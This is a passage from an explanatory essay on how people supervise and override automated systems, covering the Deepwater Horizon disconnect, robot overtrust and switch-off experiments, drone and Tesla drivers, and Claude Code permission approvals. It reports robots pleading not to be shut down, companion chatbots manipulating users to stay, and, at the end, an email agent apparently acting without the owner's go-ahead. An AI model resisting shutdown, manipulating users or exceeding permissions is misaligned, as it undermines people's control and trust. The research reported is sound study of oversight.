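The subsea supervisor, Christopher Pleasant, had meanwhile come to the bridge to disconnect the rig. According to WWL-TV, he testified that the captain told him, "Calm down, we're not EDS'ing." Pleasant went to the panel anyway. BP's well site leader, standing beside it, told him the drillers had closed the well. Pleasant saw the alarms flashing and said he was "getting off here". The well site leader then told him to press the button, and he did.

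The panel appeared to show the correct sequence, but the signal never left it. Pleasant testified that the system had no hydraulic pressure (Reuters, *Rig worker recalls race to trigger emergency system*, 2010).

About five minutes later, the installation manager arrived from his cabin and gave the captain permission to disconnect when he asked for it. When the captain passed on the order, Pleasant answered, "I already hit it." The Coast Guard puts the installation manager's arrival several minutes after the explosions, so Pleasant probably pressed the button very soon after the second explosion.

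Witnesses also differed about the panel. According to Awesome Stories, an educational website that draws on the National Commission's report to the president, the installation manager testified that "it was like the panel was dead". The Coast Guard lists both him and Pleasant as having seen lights on it, so he may have meant only that the button had no effect. The same website says the chief engineer asked Pleasant three times whether they had disconnected, and Pleasant said yes each time, finally pointing to a light. If this is accurate, the person who understood the panel best wrongly took its light as proof that the rig had disconnected. The lights could show that someone had given the command, but not that the well had closed.

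### What held the bridge crew back

Doubt about whether the well was still flowing explains much of the hesitation. The last report from the drill floor was that the toolpusher was closing the well, and BP's well site leader believed it was closed. If it was, disconnecting would have achieved little and set a rig without thrusters adrift. But the well site leader changed his mind within seconds when Pleasant insisted, which suggests that he was not very sure. The captain refused to disconnect after two explosions, while the derrick was on fire. The rig was clearly in serious danger by then, even if he could reasonably doubt that the well was still flowing.

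Concern about losing drilling time to a needless stop is a poor explanation for the captain's words, because the rig was already burning. It better explains why people had earlier bypassed the shutdown system, and perhaps why the drilling crew responded slowly to the abnormal pressures. The second explanation is speculative, since the Coast Guard found that the crew had misunderstood the readings, and a crew that saw no emergency would have had no reason to weigh the lost time.

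The evidence of divided command is clearer. The captain asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect when, under the company's own rules, the captain should have been in charge. His earlier refusal makes sense if he thought the decision belonged to the manager, who had not yet arrived. The Coast Guard believes this confusion may have delayed the disconnect, but by its own chronology the delay was very short, because Pleasant, a supervisor, ignored the captain and went straight to the panel. If Pleasant had obeyed, the disconnect attempt would have come at least five minutes later.

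Poor preparation made this worse. The crew held fire drills every week at 10:30 on Sunday, and excused people who were busy drilling the well. Two days before the blowout, the installation manager wrote that the crew should treat drills as "the real deal". They practised for losing control of a well and for abandoning the rig separately, but never together. The Coast Guard found that Transocean had not trained them in when to disconnect or shut down the engines. The people on the bridge had not rehearsed who would do what, so they had to settle who was in charge during the emergency.

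Fear is easiest to see at the lifeboats. A crane operator testified that people were too scared to count themselves accurately. Fear made one man act sooner, and he jumped into the sea because he thought the headcount was taking too long. The evidence of fear on the bridge is weaker. Both in his anger at the officer who sent the distress signal and in his reply to Pleasant, the captain objected to an emergency measure that someone else had started. Stress, disbelief or a wish to control who did what could explain this. However, he did not freeze. He gave the order to abandon the rig, stayed behind when the lifeboats left, and let a liferaft go without him before he jumped.

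Fear of blame was common at Transocean. In March 2010, the classification society Lloyd's Register surveyed staff at the company's offices and on its vessels. Of the participants, 43.6% worked in fear of reprisal after an incident or near miss, and nearly 40% believed that the company used investigations to apportion blame. The Coast Guard argues that such people are unlikely to report hazards when stopping work is expensive. That is plausible for the weeks before the blowout, when nobody used the company's procedure for a safety stoppage, but the survey cannot show what the captain felt on the bridge.

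### Whether an earlier attempt would have worked

Pleasant's argument with the captain delayed the attempt to disconnect by a few seconds, but probably made no difference to the outcome. The button failed because there was no hydraulic power. The explosions had most likely caused that failure, and they happened before the captain refused.

An attempt before the explosions would have been more likely to work, because the rig still had electrical power and probably its connection to the blowout preventer. But the bridge had very little time. The Coast Guard places the jolt, the first alarms and both explosions at about 21:50. An officer could have used the EDS before the explosions only by acting on the first gas alarms without knowing their cause. The drilling crew had more time, and they had their own control panel.

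Even a command that reached the seabed might not have closed the well. The Chemical Safety Board found that the preventer failed to seal because the drill pipe inside it had buckled, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. An earlier command would have helped only if the blades had closed while the pipe was still straight enough for them to cut it and seal the well. Neglect may also have made the preventer less likely to work. The manufacturer had last certified it in December 2000, although industry guidelines called for inspection and certification every three to five years.

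The deadman was designed to activate without a human decision when certain connections were lost, and the explosions apparently cut those connections. The well still flowed for 87 days. Either the deadman failed to activate or it activated without sealing the well, so removing human hesitation at that stage was not enough to stop the flow. A disconnect command sent several minutes earlier might still have worked.

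Closing the preventer would also not have removed the gas above it in the riser. By the time the bridge received its first alarms, mud was shooting out of the derrick and gas had reached the rig. A successful disconnect then might have cut off the fire's fuel and saved the rig, but it could easily have come too late to prevent the first explosion. Preventing that explosion would probably have required action during the preceding 50 minutes. If the crew had understood the pressures during that time, they could have tried to close the well without disconnecting.

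The bridge crew might have achieved more by stopping the engines. Detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes could warn of gas but did not shut the engines down, and the officer on watch had neither training nor a procedure that told her to do so. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. But it would also have cut power to the thrusters while the rig was still attached to the well, and a drifting rig could have damaged the riser. She would have had to weigh these dangers within moments, while the engine control room was calling to ask her what was happening.

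## Robots that mislead people or ask not to be switched off

On the Deepwater Horizon, colleagues argued for or against the disconnect. A machine can also influence the person who is supposed to overrule it, especially if its designers have given it a voice, a face or arms. In some experiments, a robot gives bad directions in what looks like an emergency. In others, it objects when someone is about to switch it off. Most participants were students or other members of a university with no training on the robot, and in the main experiments a hidden experimenter controlled it.

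### Following a guide robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. They recruited 26 people at Georgia Tech, paid them $10 each and did not tell them to expect an emergency. Each participant followed the robot to a meeting room, closed the door and filled in a survey. The robot took an efficient route with 13 of them and a roundabout one with the rest. On the roundabout route, according to the press release *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and circled there.

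Meanwhile, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The robot, labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" in red letters, then directed the participant to an exit at the back of the building. The participant could also leave by a doorway marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it go the wrong way. Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that people usually leave a building by the door they came in through, which makes this result more striking. Robinette had expected to find too little trust. He told The Christian Science Monitor that he thought some people would follow the robot, but not all.

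The 100% figure depends on who is counted. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people began the experiment, the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and another two stayed in the room when the alarm sounded. If those two count, 26 of 28 people followed the robot, or 93%. The sample is also small, so even if all 13 people who had seen the robot fail followed it, the true rate among such people could be as low as about 75%.

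Another 16 people took part in variants with more obvious failures, such as a robot that stopped moving. In a variant with six participants, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette reported in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow the robot were therefore all among the 16 in the variants. Obvious failures during the emergency seem to have weakened the robot's influence, although the groups were too small to show by how much.

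Participants said afterwards that they had trusted the robot. Wagner also reports that they had concentrated on it and that few had noticed the exit sign, so many may never have weighed the robot's directions against the sign. Similarly, the officers of the Royal Majesty kept their attention on one display while evidence against it appeared elsewhere. But the participants knew the door they had come in by, so missing the sign does not fully explain why they ignored that door.

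### When people did not follow the robot

In similar evacuations that Robinette and his co-authors had simulated on a computer, people tended not to follow a robot that had made a mistake. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase overtrust, because people who feel threatened hand over responsibility to the machine. GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, similarly suggested that the robot became an authority figure during the emergency. But participants in the building, unlike those at a computer, also had a physical robot in front of them and had already followed it once at an experimenter's request.

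In the computer version, a short message from the robot could restore trust lost after it made a mistake. The messages Wagner lists included an apology, a promise to be a better guide and a claim that the other exit was blocked. About 23% of participants trusted the robot if it gave the message early, just after the mistake, and about 70% if it gave the message late, when they were choosing an exit. The later message made people more willing to follow a guide that they had good reason to doubt. It did not make their trust better calibrated, because the robot's skill at finding its way was the same in both cases.

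Other people can weaken a robot's influence. *Overtrust of robots* tested participants one at a time, so its result from the smoke-filled hallway is a poor guide to how a group would behave. In the simulations of *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a crowd running to a different exit. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another team's test, in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions.

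### Odd requests from a robot

People may also do what a faulty robot asks when there is no emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), participants spent time with a home companion robot that worked either correctly or with faults. The robot then made unusual requests. Its faults changed how participants saw it much more than whether they did what it asked. Patton found the same gap between trust and reliance in studies of automation.

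In most of these experiments, participants knew that researchers were studying them and could assume they would not be harmed. The students in a study by Booth and colleagues (2017), which Wagner summarises, did not know they were in an experiment when a robot asked them to let it through a secure door. They had recently received a warning about security. When the robot gave an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in.

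The 13 had noticed and understood a possible danger, so their failure was in deciding what to do. People can easily say afterwards that they had thought of a bomb, and some of the 13 may have thought of it only when an interviewer brought it up. Even so, the study shows that people may comply with a robot outside a laboratory game.

### Switching off a robot that begs

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues measured how long people hesitated before switching off a robot. They used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat-like face that can smile or frown. The study had 49 participants, mostly from Eindhoven University of Technology, but software and procedural errors reduced the number analysed to 38.

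Each participant spent eight minutes with the iCat playing Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden combination of colours. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and was either polite or pushy about them. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality for good.

The experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie from another room. The robot immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants switched it off with a dial. The robot's speech slowed as they turned the dial, and sped up again if they turned it back.

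All 38 switched it off. According to the paper, they were alone with the robot, and nobody forced or further encouraged them after the instruction, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* later reported that an observing scientist had forced them to. Those who had played with the clever, polite robot took almost three times as long to switch it off as those who had played with the less clever, pushy one. Bartneck and his co-authors advise great care with these results, because each of the four groups had only eight to 11 people.

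The robot begged in every group, so the experiment cannot show what difference the begging made. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, compared people whose robot begged with people whose robot did not. The 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes planning a week of activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and answering its questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of them and kept to the task with the rest.

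The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In about half the sessions, Nao pleaded with the participant not to switch it off and said it was scared that it would "not brighten up again". Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether the robot had been sociable or businesslike beforehand made no significant difference to this choice.

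The people who did switch off the robots took these average times:

| Experiment | Robot's earlier behaviour | Did it object? | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Good suggestions, polite | Yes | 34.5 s |
| Bartneck and colleagues | Poor suggestions, polite | Yes | 17.7 s |
| Bartneck and colleagues | Good suggestions, pushy | Yes | 15.3 s |
| Bartneck and colleagues | Poor suggestions, pushy | Yes | 11.8 s |
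| Horstmann and colleagues | Businesslike | Yes | 14.4 s |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Sociable | Yes | 6.2 s |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Sociable | No | 5.1 s |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Businesslike | No | 4.3 s |

The two sets of times are not directly comparable. Bartneck and his co-authors timed participants from the instruction until the dial reached "off", so their figures include time spent listening to the robot beg. Horstmann and her co-authors started timing after the objection and stopped when the participant first pressed the button. Individual times also varied widely. In the group that heard a businesslike robot object, the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds, more than the average, so a few very slow people probably account for much of the difference.

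Horstmann's team asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would continue the conversation, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. Bartneck's paper reports no reasons, but in an email to Popular Science he attributed the hesitation to people seeing robots as "somewhat alive".

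### Pity, surprise and obedience

Many researchers explain these results with the media equation, a theory from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. Reeves and Nass argue that people automatically treat a machine by the same social rules they use with each other if it gives a few social cues, such as speech, even though they know it is a machine. The reasons people gave for leaving Nao on fit this theory well, since feeling sorry for a robot means treating it somewhat like a living being.

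Very slight cues can affect how people feel about switching off a robot. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had no face or voice. For about two minutes beforehand, the arm had moved as if it were watching them sort screws. For half the students, all its motors then cut out at once, as they normally would, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 described this in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and only three of the 20 described it negatively. The arm did not object to being switched off, and the study did not measure hesitation, so the results show only how people felt about a shutdown they had already carried out. It remains untested whether that feeling would make them slower to do it again.

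Sympathy explains the delays less well than it explains the refusals. Participants liked the sociable Nao better than the businesslike one, and those who liked it more reported slightly more stress afterwards. But when the robot objected, participants switched the sociable one off faster, the opposite of what Horstmann and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that the businesslike robot's sudden emotional outburst conflicted with what participants thought it was, and that they needed time to make sense of it.

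This is surprise in the sense used for pilots, and it could explain a pause of several seconds. It explains less well why people left the robot on, since only one person gave surprise as a reason and the sociable robot's objection was about as persuasive as the businesslike one's. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing an unexpected result, so it needs a separate test.

Obedience to the experimenter probably explains much of the difference between the two switch-off studies. Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, and none refused, although they believed it would lose its memory forever. Horstmann's participants could choose, and 30% of those who heard the robot object left it on. At that rate, about 11 of Bartneck's 38 participants would have left the iCat on. The robots and their pleas also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Horstmann and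 her co-authors describe another experiment by Bartneck that also suggests obedience plays a role. It repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot in place of the human victim. An experimenter urged participants to continue whenever they wanted to stop, and all of them gave the robot the maximum shock, compared with 40% in the version with a person.

Participants in the smoke-filled hallway may have followed the robot partly out of obedience. An experimenter had asked them to follow it to the meeting room, and nobody withdrew that request when the alarm sounded. The robot also carried a label that gave its purpose as guiding people in emergencies. In Lee and See's terms, participants may have given more weight to information about the robot's purpose than to information about its performance.

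Participants may also have thought that everything was part of the test. According to Wagner, those in the evacuation study gave the emergency low scores for realism. Someone who believes the smoke is fake risks nothing by following the robot, and may do so to be helpful or to see what happens next. This is a serious objection to calling the result overtrust, which implies that people accepted a risk. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in the computer evacuations knew there was no fire, but were still less willing to follow a robot that had made a mistake, and the students at the secure door did not know there was a test.

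The same doubt applies to the switch-off studies. A participant who hears a robot beg to stay on may guess that the researchers want to see whether begging works, and leave it on out of curiosity. Those who said they wanted to continue the conversation, or that they had a free choice, may have had this motive. But most of the 14 mentioned pity or the robot's wishes. Horstmann and her co-authors acknowledge that participants probably felt observed, and suggest repeating the experiment in homes or workplaces.

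None of these studies measured fear of harm the way the simulator studies measured startle. The smoke and alarm added urgency, and participants reported more confusion, but the low realism scores make strong fear unlikely. Wagner warns that researchers cannot assume laboratory results apply to evacuations, because people under threat behave differently. The evacuation experiment therefore gives better evidence about trust than about panic.

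### Later studies and chatbots

A later study by Őrsi and colleagues (2024), summarised by Oberlender and Erel, found that people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely than those with negative attitudes to grant a robot's request to stay on. This agrees with Horstmann's finding that a robot's objection had no effect on hesitation among people with strongly negative attitudes. The study supports the general finding that attitudes and objections matter, but it did not exactly repeat either switch-off experiment.

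No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people will shut down a conversational AI system that objects. The closest evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which examined how people responded when a companion chatbot used emotional tactics to keep them talking after they had said goodbye. The share who carried on out of politeness ranged from 22.4%, when the chatbot hinted that they would miss something, to 55.3%, when it complained that they were leaving too soon. When the chatbot wrote as if it could physically hold them back, 43.5% continued politely, although this tactic provoked the most negative responses. One participant reassured a chatbot that had said it feared being left alone.

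Ending a chat differs from shutting down a system because the chatbot remains available afterwards. Someone who stays for another message has delayed a goodbye, not failed to stop a system. Still, the responses show that text alone can prompt people to be polite. If people hesitate to shut down a chatbot for the same reason, a robot's physical presence is not essential to that hesitation.

### What differs for a trained operator

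An operator has a duty to stop a malfunctioning machine, so their position is closer to that of Bartneck's participants, who were told to switch the robot off, than to that of Horstmann's, who could choose. This suggests that a robot's objection is more likely to delay an operator than to make them refuse. In Horstmann's experiment, people who heard the objection and still switched the robot off took about five seconds longer on average than those who heard none. A delay that long would hardly matter with a slowly overheating tank, but it could matter for a pilot close to the ground, like those in Martin's simulator.

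Participants could leave Nao on for another few minutes out of kindness without harming anyone. But an operator who leaves a dangerous machine on puts people at risk, and thinking about those people should counteract any pity for the machine. Training would also help operators use the control. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, only 36 managed it at the first attempt and 11 needed help from the experimenter, although the experimenter had shown them the button beforehand.

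Technical knowledge may protect operators from being swayed by a robot's objections less than expected. In Horstmann's experiment, the robot's objection made people who were keen on technology hesitate longer, but it made no significant difference to people with little interest in technology. Horstmann and her co-authors think the enthusiasts were curious about what the robot would do next. Engineers who supervise an unusual machine might react the same way, although they would also have seen it behave oddly many times. Oberlender and Erel note that the effect of repeated shutdowns still needs study.

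A gentler shutdown could make the operator's task less unpleasant, but the folding arm took time to close, which would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. Students also rated it as more likeable, intelligent and lifelike than the arm that collapsed. Bartneck and his co-authors believe that people hesitate longer to switch off machines that seem alive. If so, the gentler design might make operators slower to shut the machine down the next time.

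Unlike the participants, an operator also has a reason to listen to a machine's objections. Nao said only that it was scared, not what would happen if participants pressed the button. An industrial system might warn that a shutdown would leave a valve open or drop a load, and the warning might be correct. The operator would then have to decide whether to believe a malfunctioning machine, when ignoring it could make things worse. The evacuation experiments suggest that a plausible explanation can be very persuasive when people are deciding what to do, even if it comes from a robot that has just made a mistake. The switch-off experiments did not test warnings about the consequences of a shutdown.

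## People supervising drones, driving software and AI agents

Participants in the robot experiments had spent only a few minutes with the machine. Drone pilots, drivers who use automated driving software and programmers who use AI agents may supervise the same system for months or years. The system works correctly most of the time, and they have to recognise the few occasions when they need to intervene. Evidence about these supervisors comes mainly from interviews and one company's usage records, which describe everyday supervision well but rarely show why a person acted at a particular moment.

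### What drone pilots could not see or hear

A pilot on the ground cannot feel a drone shake or hear its engine change pitch. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, who had all flown them beyond line of sight. Five served in the Royal Air Force and four worked for companies. They had flown such drones for an average of 527 hours.

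Each pilot described one event in which they had decided to intervene and another in which the system had intervened or signalled that the crew needed to act.

| Who began the intervention | Reason | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Bad weather | 3 |
| Pilot | A failure that the system had not yet reported | 3 |
| Pilot | A mistaken input by the user | 2 |
| Pilot | Other aircraft nearby | 1 |
| System | Failure of the sensors that supply air data, such as airspeed | 4 |
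| System | Failure of a generator, engine, battery sensor, motion sensor or communications link | 5 (one each) |

While dealing with a problem, pilots talked proportionately more about diagnosing the fault when the system had begun the intervention, and more about watching the weather and other surroundings when they had begun it themselves. An alert therefore helped pilots notice a problem, but they still had to work out the cause.

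Displays were often the pilots' only source of information, but many showed the current value of a reading without its recent history. Pilots could not easily see how fast something was getting worse, or spot a problem before it triggered a warning. Some data went out of date without any obvious sign, much as the Royal Majesty's receiver kept supplying plausible positions after it had lost its signal. On some systems, pilots also had to remember the safe limits for a reading.

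Several drone pilots missed being able to hear the aircraft. Those who had worked as safety pilots had stood close enough to hear it, and they said changes in the noise had helped them decide what to do. Grindley and colleagues found no published research on whether artificial sounds would help drone pilots detect and solve problems.

### Trust when manual control is not available

The pilots most often linked low trust to not knowing enough about how the automation worked or what the aircraft was doing. One pilot did not trust the automation during an event "because I don't know what it's doing". This agrees with results from British railway signallers, for whom understanding the automation mattered most. The pilots most often attributed higher trust to direct experience of the system working, including after a failure.

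Poor understanding can also cause needless interventions. One pilot said that automatic speed and height controls can seem to do the opposite of what the pilot asked, and "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing". Another pilot deliberately let a protection feature work "rather than completely take control back and panic". A third suspected the aircraft might act on bad data and added airspeed as a precaution, without taking over completely.

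Pilots often said they had to keep using the automation during a fault because they could not fly the drone by hand. Lee and Moray's rule about trust and self-confidence does not apply if there is no manual alternative.

The interviews contain little about fear, but the method was not designed to find it. Grindley and colleagues used a standard set of questions about pilots' knowledge, actions and surroundings, and added questions about trust. The scheme had no category for a pilot's physical or mental state. Some pilots mentioned fatigue and workload anyway, including one who had been "at capacity". The researchers recommend asking about these directly in future.

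The sample also leaves out the worst outcomes, because the researchers asked for events that had not ended in a crash. More than half of the interviews were with Royal Air Force crews of a single type of drone, the MQ-9A Reaper. The researchers ranked factors by how often pilots mentioned them, which may not match how much each factor affected the pilots' decisions.

### Drivers who supervise Tesla's software

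A driver feels the car's movements and can take over immediately with the wheel or pedals, but has less time to react than most drone pilots and is personally in danger. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 people who used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch continuously and remains responsible for the car.

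The interviews took place between March and July 2024, so participants described the software as it was then. All had used it for at least six months, and 15 of the 17 reported using it at least 90% of the time.

Trust grew mainly from good performance. One driver said the car drove perfectly in a storm when the driver could barely see through the windscreen, and that it swerved away from a vehicle that had run a red light. Others said their cars detected cyclists and pedestrians before they did, and that long journeys were less tiring.

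This comfort made it harder to keep watching. One participant admitted briefly falling asleep on a motorway, and another said that a person could "zone out" and forget they were driving. A third felt nervous when returning to manual control. Under Lee and Moray's rule, a driver who feels nervous about taking control may be slow to switch the software off.

The software's mistakes were also hard to predict. One driver said that at a familiar junction the car might behave the same way 98 times out of 100, then suddenly do something different. The driver was speaking in round numbers, but at that rate a commuter who crossed the junction twice a day would see an unexpected manoeuvre about once every 25 days. That is often enough to be dangerous but too seldom to keep most people alert.

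Drivers became more vigilant after a surprise. One had to steer manually when the car failed to account for other vehicles merging, and one took over when the car came within perhaps a foot of slowing trucks. Another found it stressful to wonder whether the car would respond as expected, even when nothing had gone wrong. Some anxiety was useful because it kept drivers watching. It could also lessen with practice. One participant said that after several takeovers "it wasn't as scary anymore".

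Software updates could undo what drivers had learned. One participant described having to rebuild trust after each update by relearning what the car could do. Drivers have to do this on public roads. In Lee and See's terms, they are trying to maintain high temporal specificity, meaning trust that changes as the car's capabilities change.

### Responsibility without training

Nobody disputed the drivers' authority to take over, but the drivers were less certain what the company and regulators expected of them, and who else might be responsible if something went wrong. They had little or no formal instruction, and many learned from YouTube or other owners. One pointed out that anyone could subscribe for $99 a month. Another believed no government or company would accept liability, leaving the driver solely responsible.

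Feeling responsible gave drivers a reason to stay alert, but they had to work out for themselves which situations the software handled badly. Some then used it only on motorways or on stretches of road where it had performed well. Others pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated, and one sometimes drove manually "just to stay sharp". Counting only complete takeovers would leave out most of these adjustments.

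Mukherjee and colleagues argue that trust can either help or hinder a driver who has to take over from the car. A driver who trusts the car and knows how it behaves may stay calm and take over smoothly, but trust can slow a driver who does not expect the car's next mistake and has not been trained to respond. The argument fits the interviews, but the researchers did not measure how well anyone responded, so it needs evidence from actual takeovers.

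More information may not always make supervision easier. Drone pilots wanted more information on their displays, but Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omeiza and colleagues in which very specific explanations of a car's actions exposed its errors and could make people more anxious without making them feel safer. This anxiety may be justified if the errors are real, but it becomes a problem if it distracts the driver from the road.

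### What interviews cannot show about readiness

A person can sincerely say they are ready to take over and still react too slowly. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes looking at the road from understanding it, from intending to intervene and from being able to control the car. A driver who glances up when the car prompts them may understand the danger or may only be following the prompt.

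Feng focuses mainly on cars that let drivers do something else until the system alerts them to take over. Tesla's software requires constant supervision, but the same distinctions apply. Several of Mukherjee's participants described themselves as watchful, but the interviews cannot show where they were looking or how quickly they would have braked. Drivers also cannot report mistakes they didn't notice. When they credit the car with preventing a crash, their account cannot show whether they would have prevented it themselves.

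Recruitment probably made the sample more favourable to the software. The researchers found participants largely through social media and personal referrals, and many belonged to online owner communities. The study excluded people who had tried the software and given up within six months. Recordings of drivers' eye movements and of the car's controls would be better evidence of readiness, especially if researchers compared drivers' responses to the same unexpected manoeuvre.

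### How programmers supervise AI agents

AI agents leave detailed records of what their operators do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. At the time, its default setting required the user to approve each action. Users could instead choose full auto-approve, which let the agent work without asking. They could interrupt it at any point.

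People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. Beginners check each step before the agent takes it, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something needs correcting, much as the railway signallers did.

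Experienced users may interrupt more often without watching more carefully, because someone who has turned off approval requests can no longer reject an action when the agent proposes it and has to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

Many interruptions were unrelated to a malfunction. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the reasons, and privacy rules prevented its staff from checking the conversations by hand.

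Most turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People who leave an agent working that long have to notice problems without regular approval requests to remind them to check, and they may be doing something else at the time.

Agents can reduce the burden on their supervisors by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic notes that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent is also unlikely to ask about a mistake it has not recognised.

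### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

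The approval rate alone cannot establish how carefully a user checks an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user rejects nine of the dangerous requests and 21 others that are harmless but unhelpful. A careless user rejects one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careless user lets through nine dangerous actions and the careful user only one.

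A high approval rate may reflect justified trust if nearly all the requests are safe. Data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users had reason to step in less often, although the figures do not show whether they caught the remaining mistakes.

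Fatigue and inattention are also different. Fatigue builds up as requests accumulate, whereas an inattentive user may miss a dangerous request at the very start because another task seems more important. Several kinds of data would help separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Justified trust | Dangerous requests are rare, and users reject more when the agent becomes less reliable |
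| Fatigue | Users catch fewer dangerous requests as a session continues, then improve after a break |
| Inattention | Users miss dangerous requests from the beginning, especially while doing something else |

Response times would also help, but a quick approval is suspicious only if the command is long or unfamiliar, because an experienced programmer can recognise a routine command almost instantly. The explanations can overlap, since a user may have good reason to trust an agent and still be too tired to notice its rare mistake.

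Users examine Claude Code's plans more closely than its permission requests, and they reject 39% of the plans. But they often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Plans also arrive less often than permission requests, and each one affects much more of the work.

The 97% figure leaves out people who had arranged not to be asked for permission. Users bypassed permission requests from the start in about a quarter of interactive sessions, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had similarly silenced detectors that woke people with false alarms.

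### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic came closer to measuring attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

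Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the command even near the start. Inattention, or a belief that nothing in the test environment could cause damage, is a better explanation.

Fatigue may not entirely explain the decline either. Anthropic's account does not mention randomizing whether the dangerous command appeared early or late. Testers who saw more than 50 requests may have been working faster or approving more carelessly from the beginning. Following the same people before and after a rest would be a stronger test.

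The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code and a mistake would not destroy anything they cared about. In this they were like people who followed a robot through smoke they did not believe was dangerous. The 13.6% rate therefore does not directly apply to programmers protecting a company's database, who may take more care.

The danger was recognisable, since an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester approved. It let through six that testers rejected. Anthropic used this result to support making the check the default instead of manual approval, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The check did worse in the company's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real use, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

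From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans used the automated check by default. Users on those plans receive fewer requests, which should reduce fatigue, but their work becomes more like that of the drone pilots and drivers, because they have to notice a problem while the agent is working and stop it in time.

### An agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, found in February 2026 that noticing a problem and deciding to stop it were not enough. She was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her home computer and took instructions through a messaging app. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

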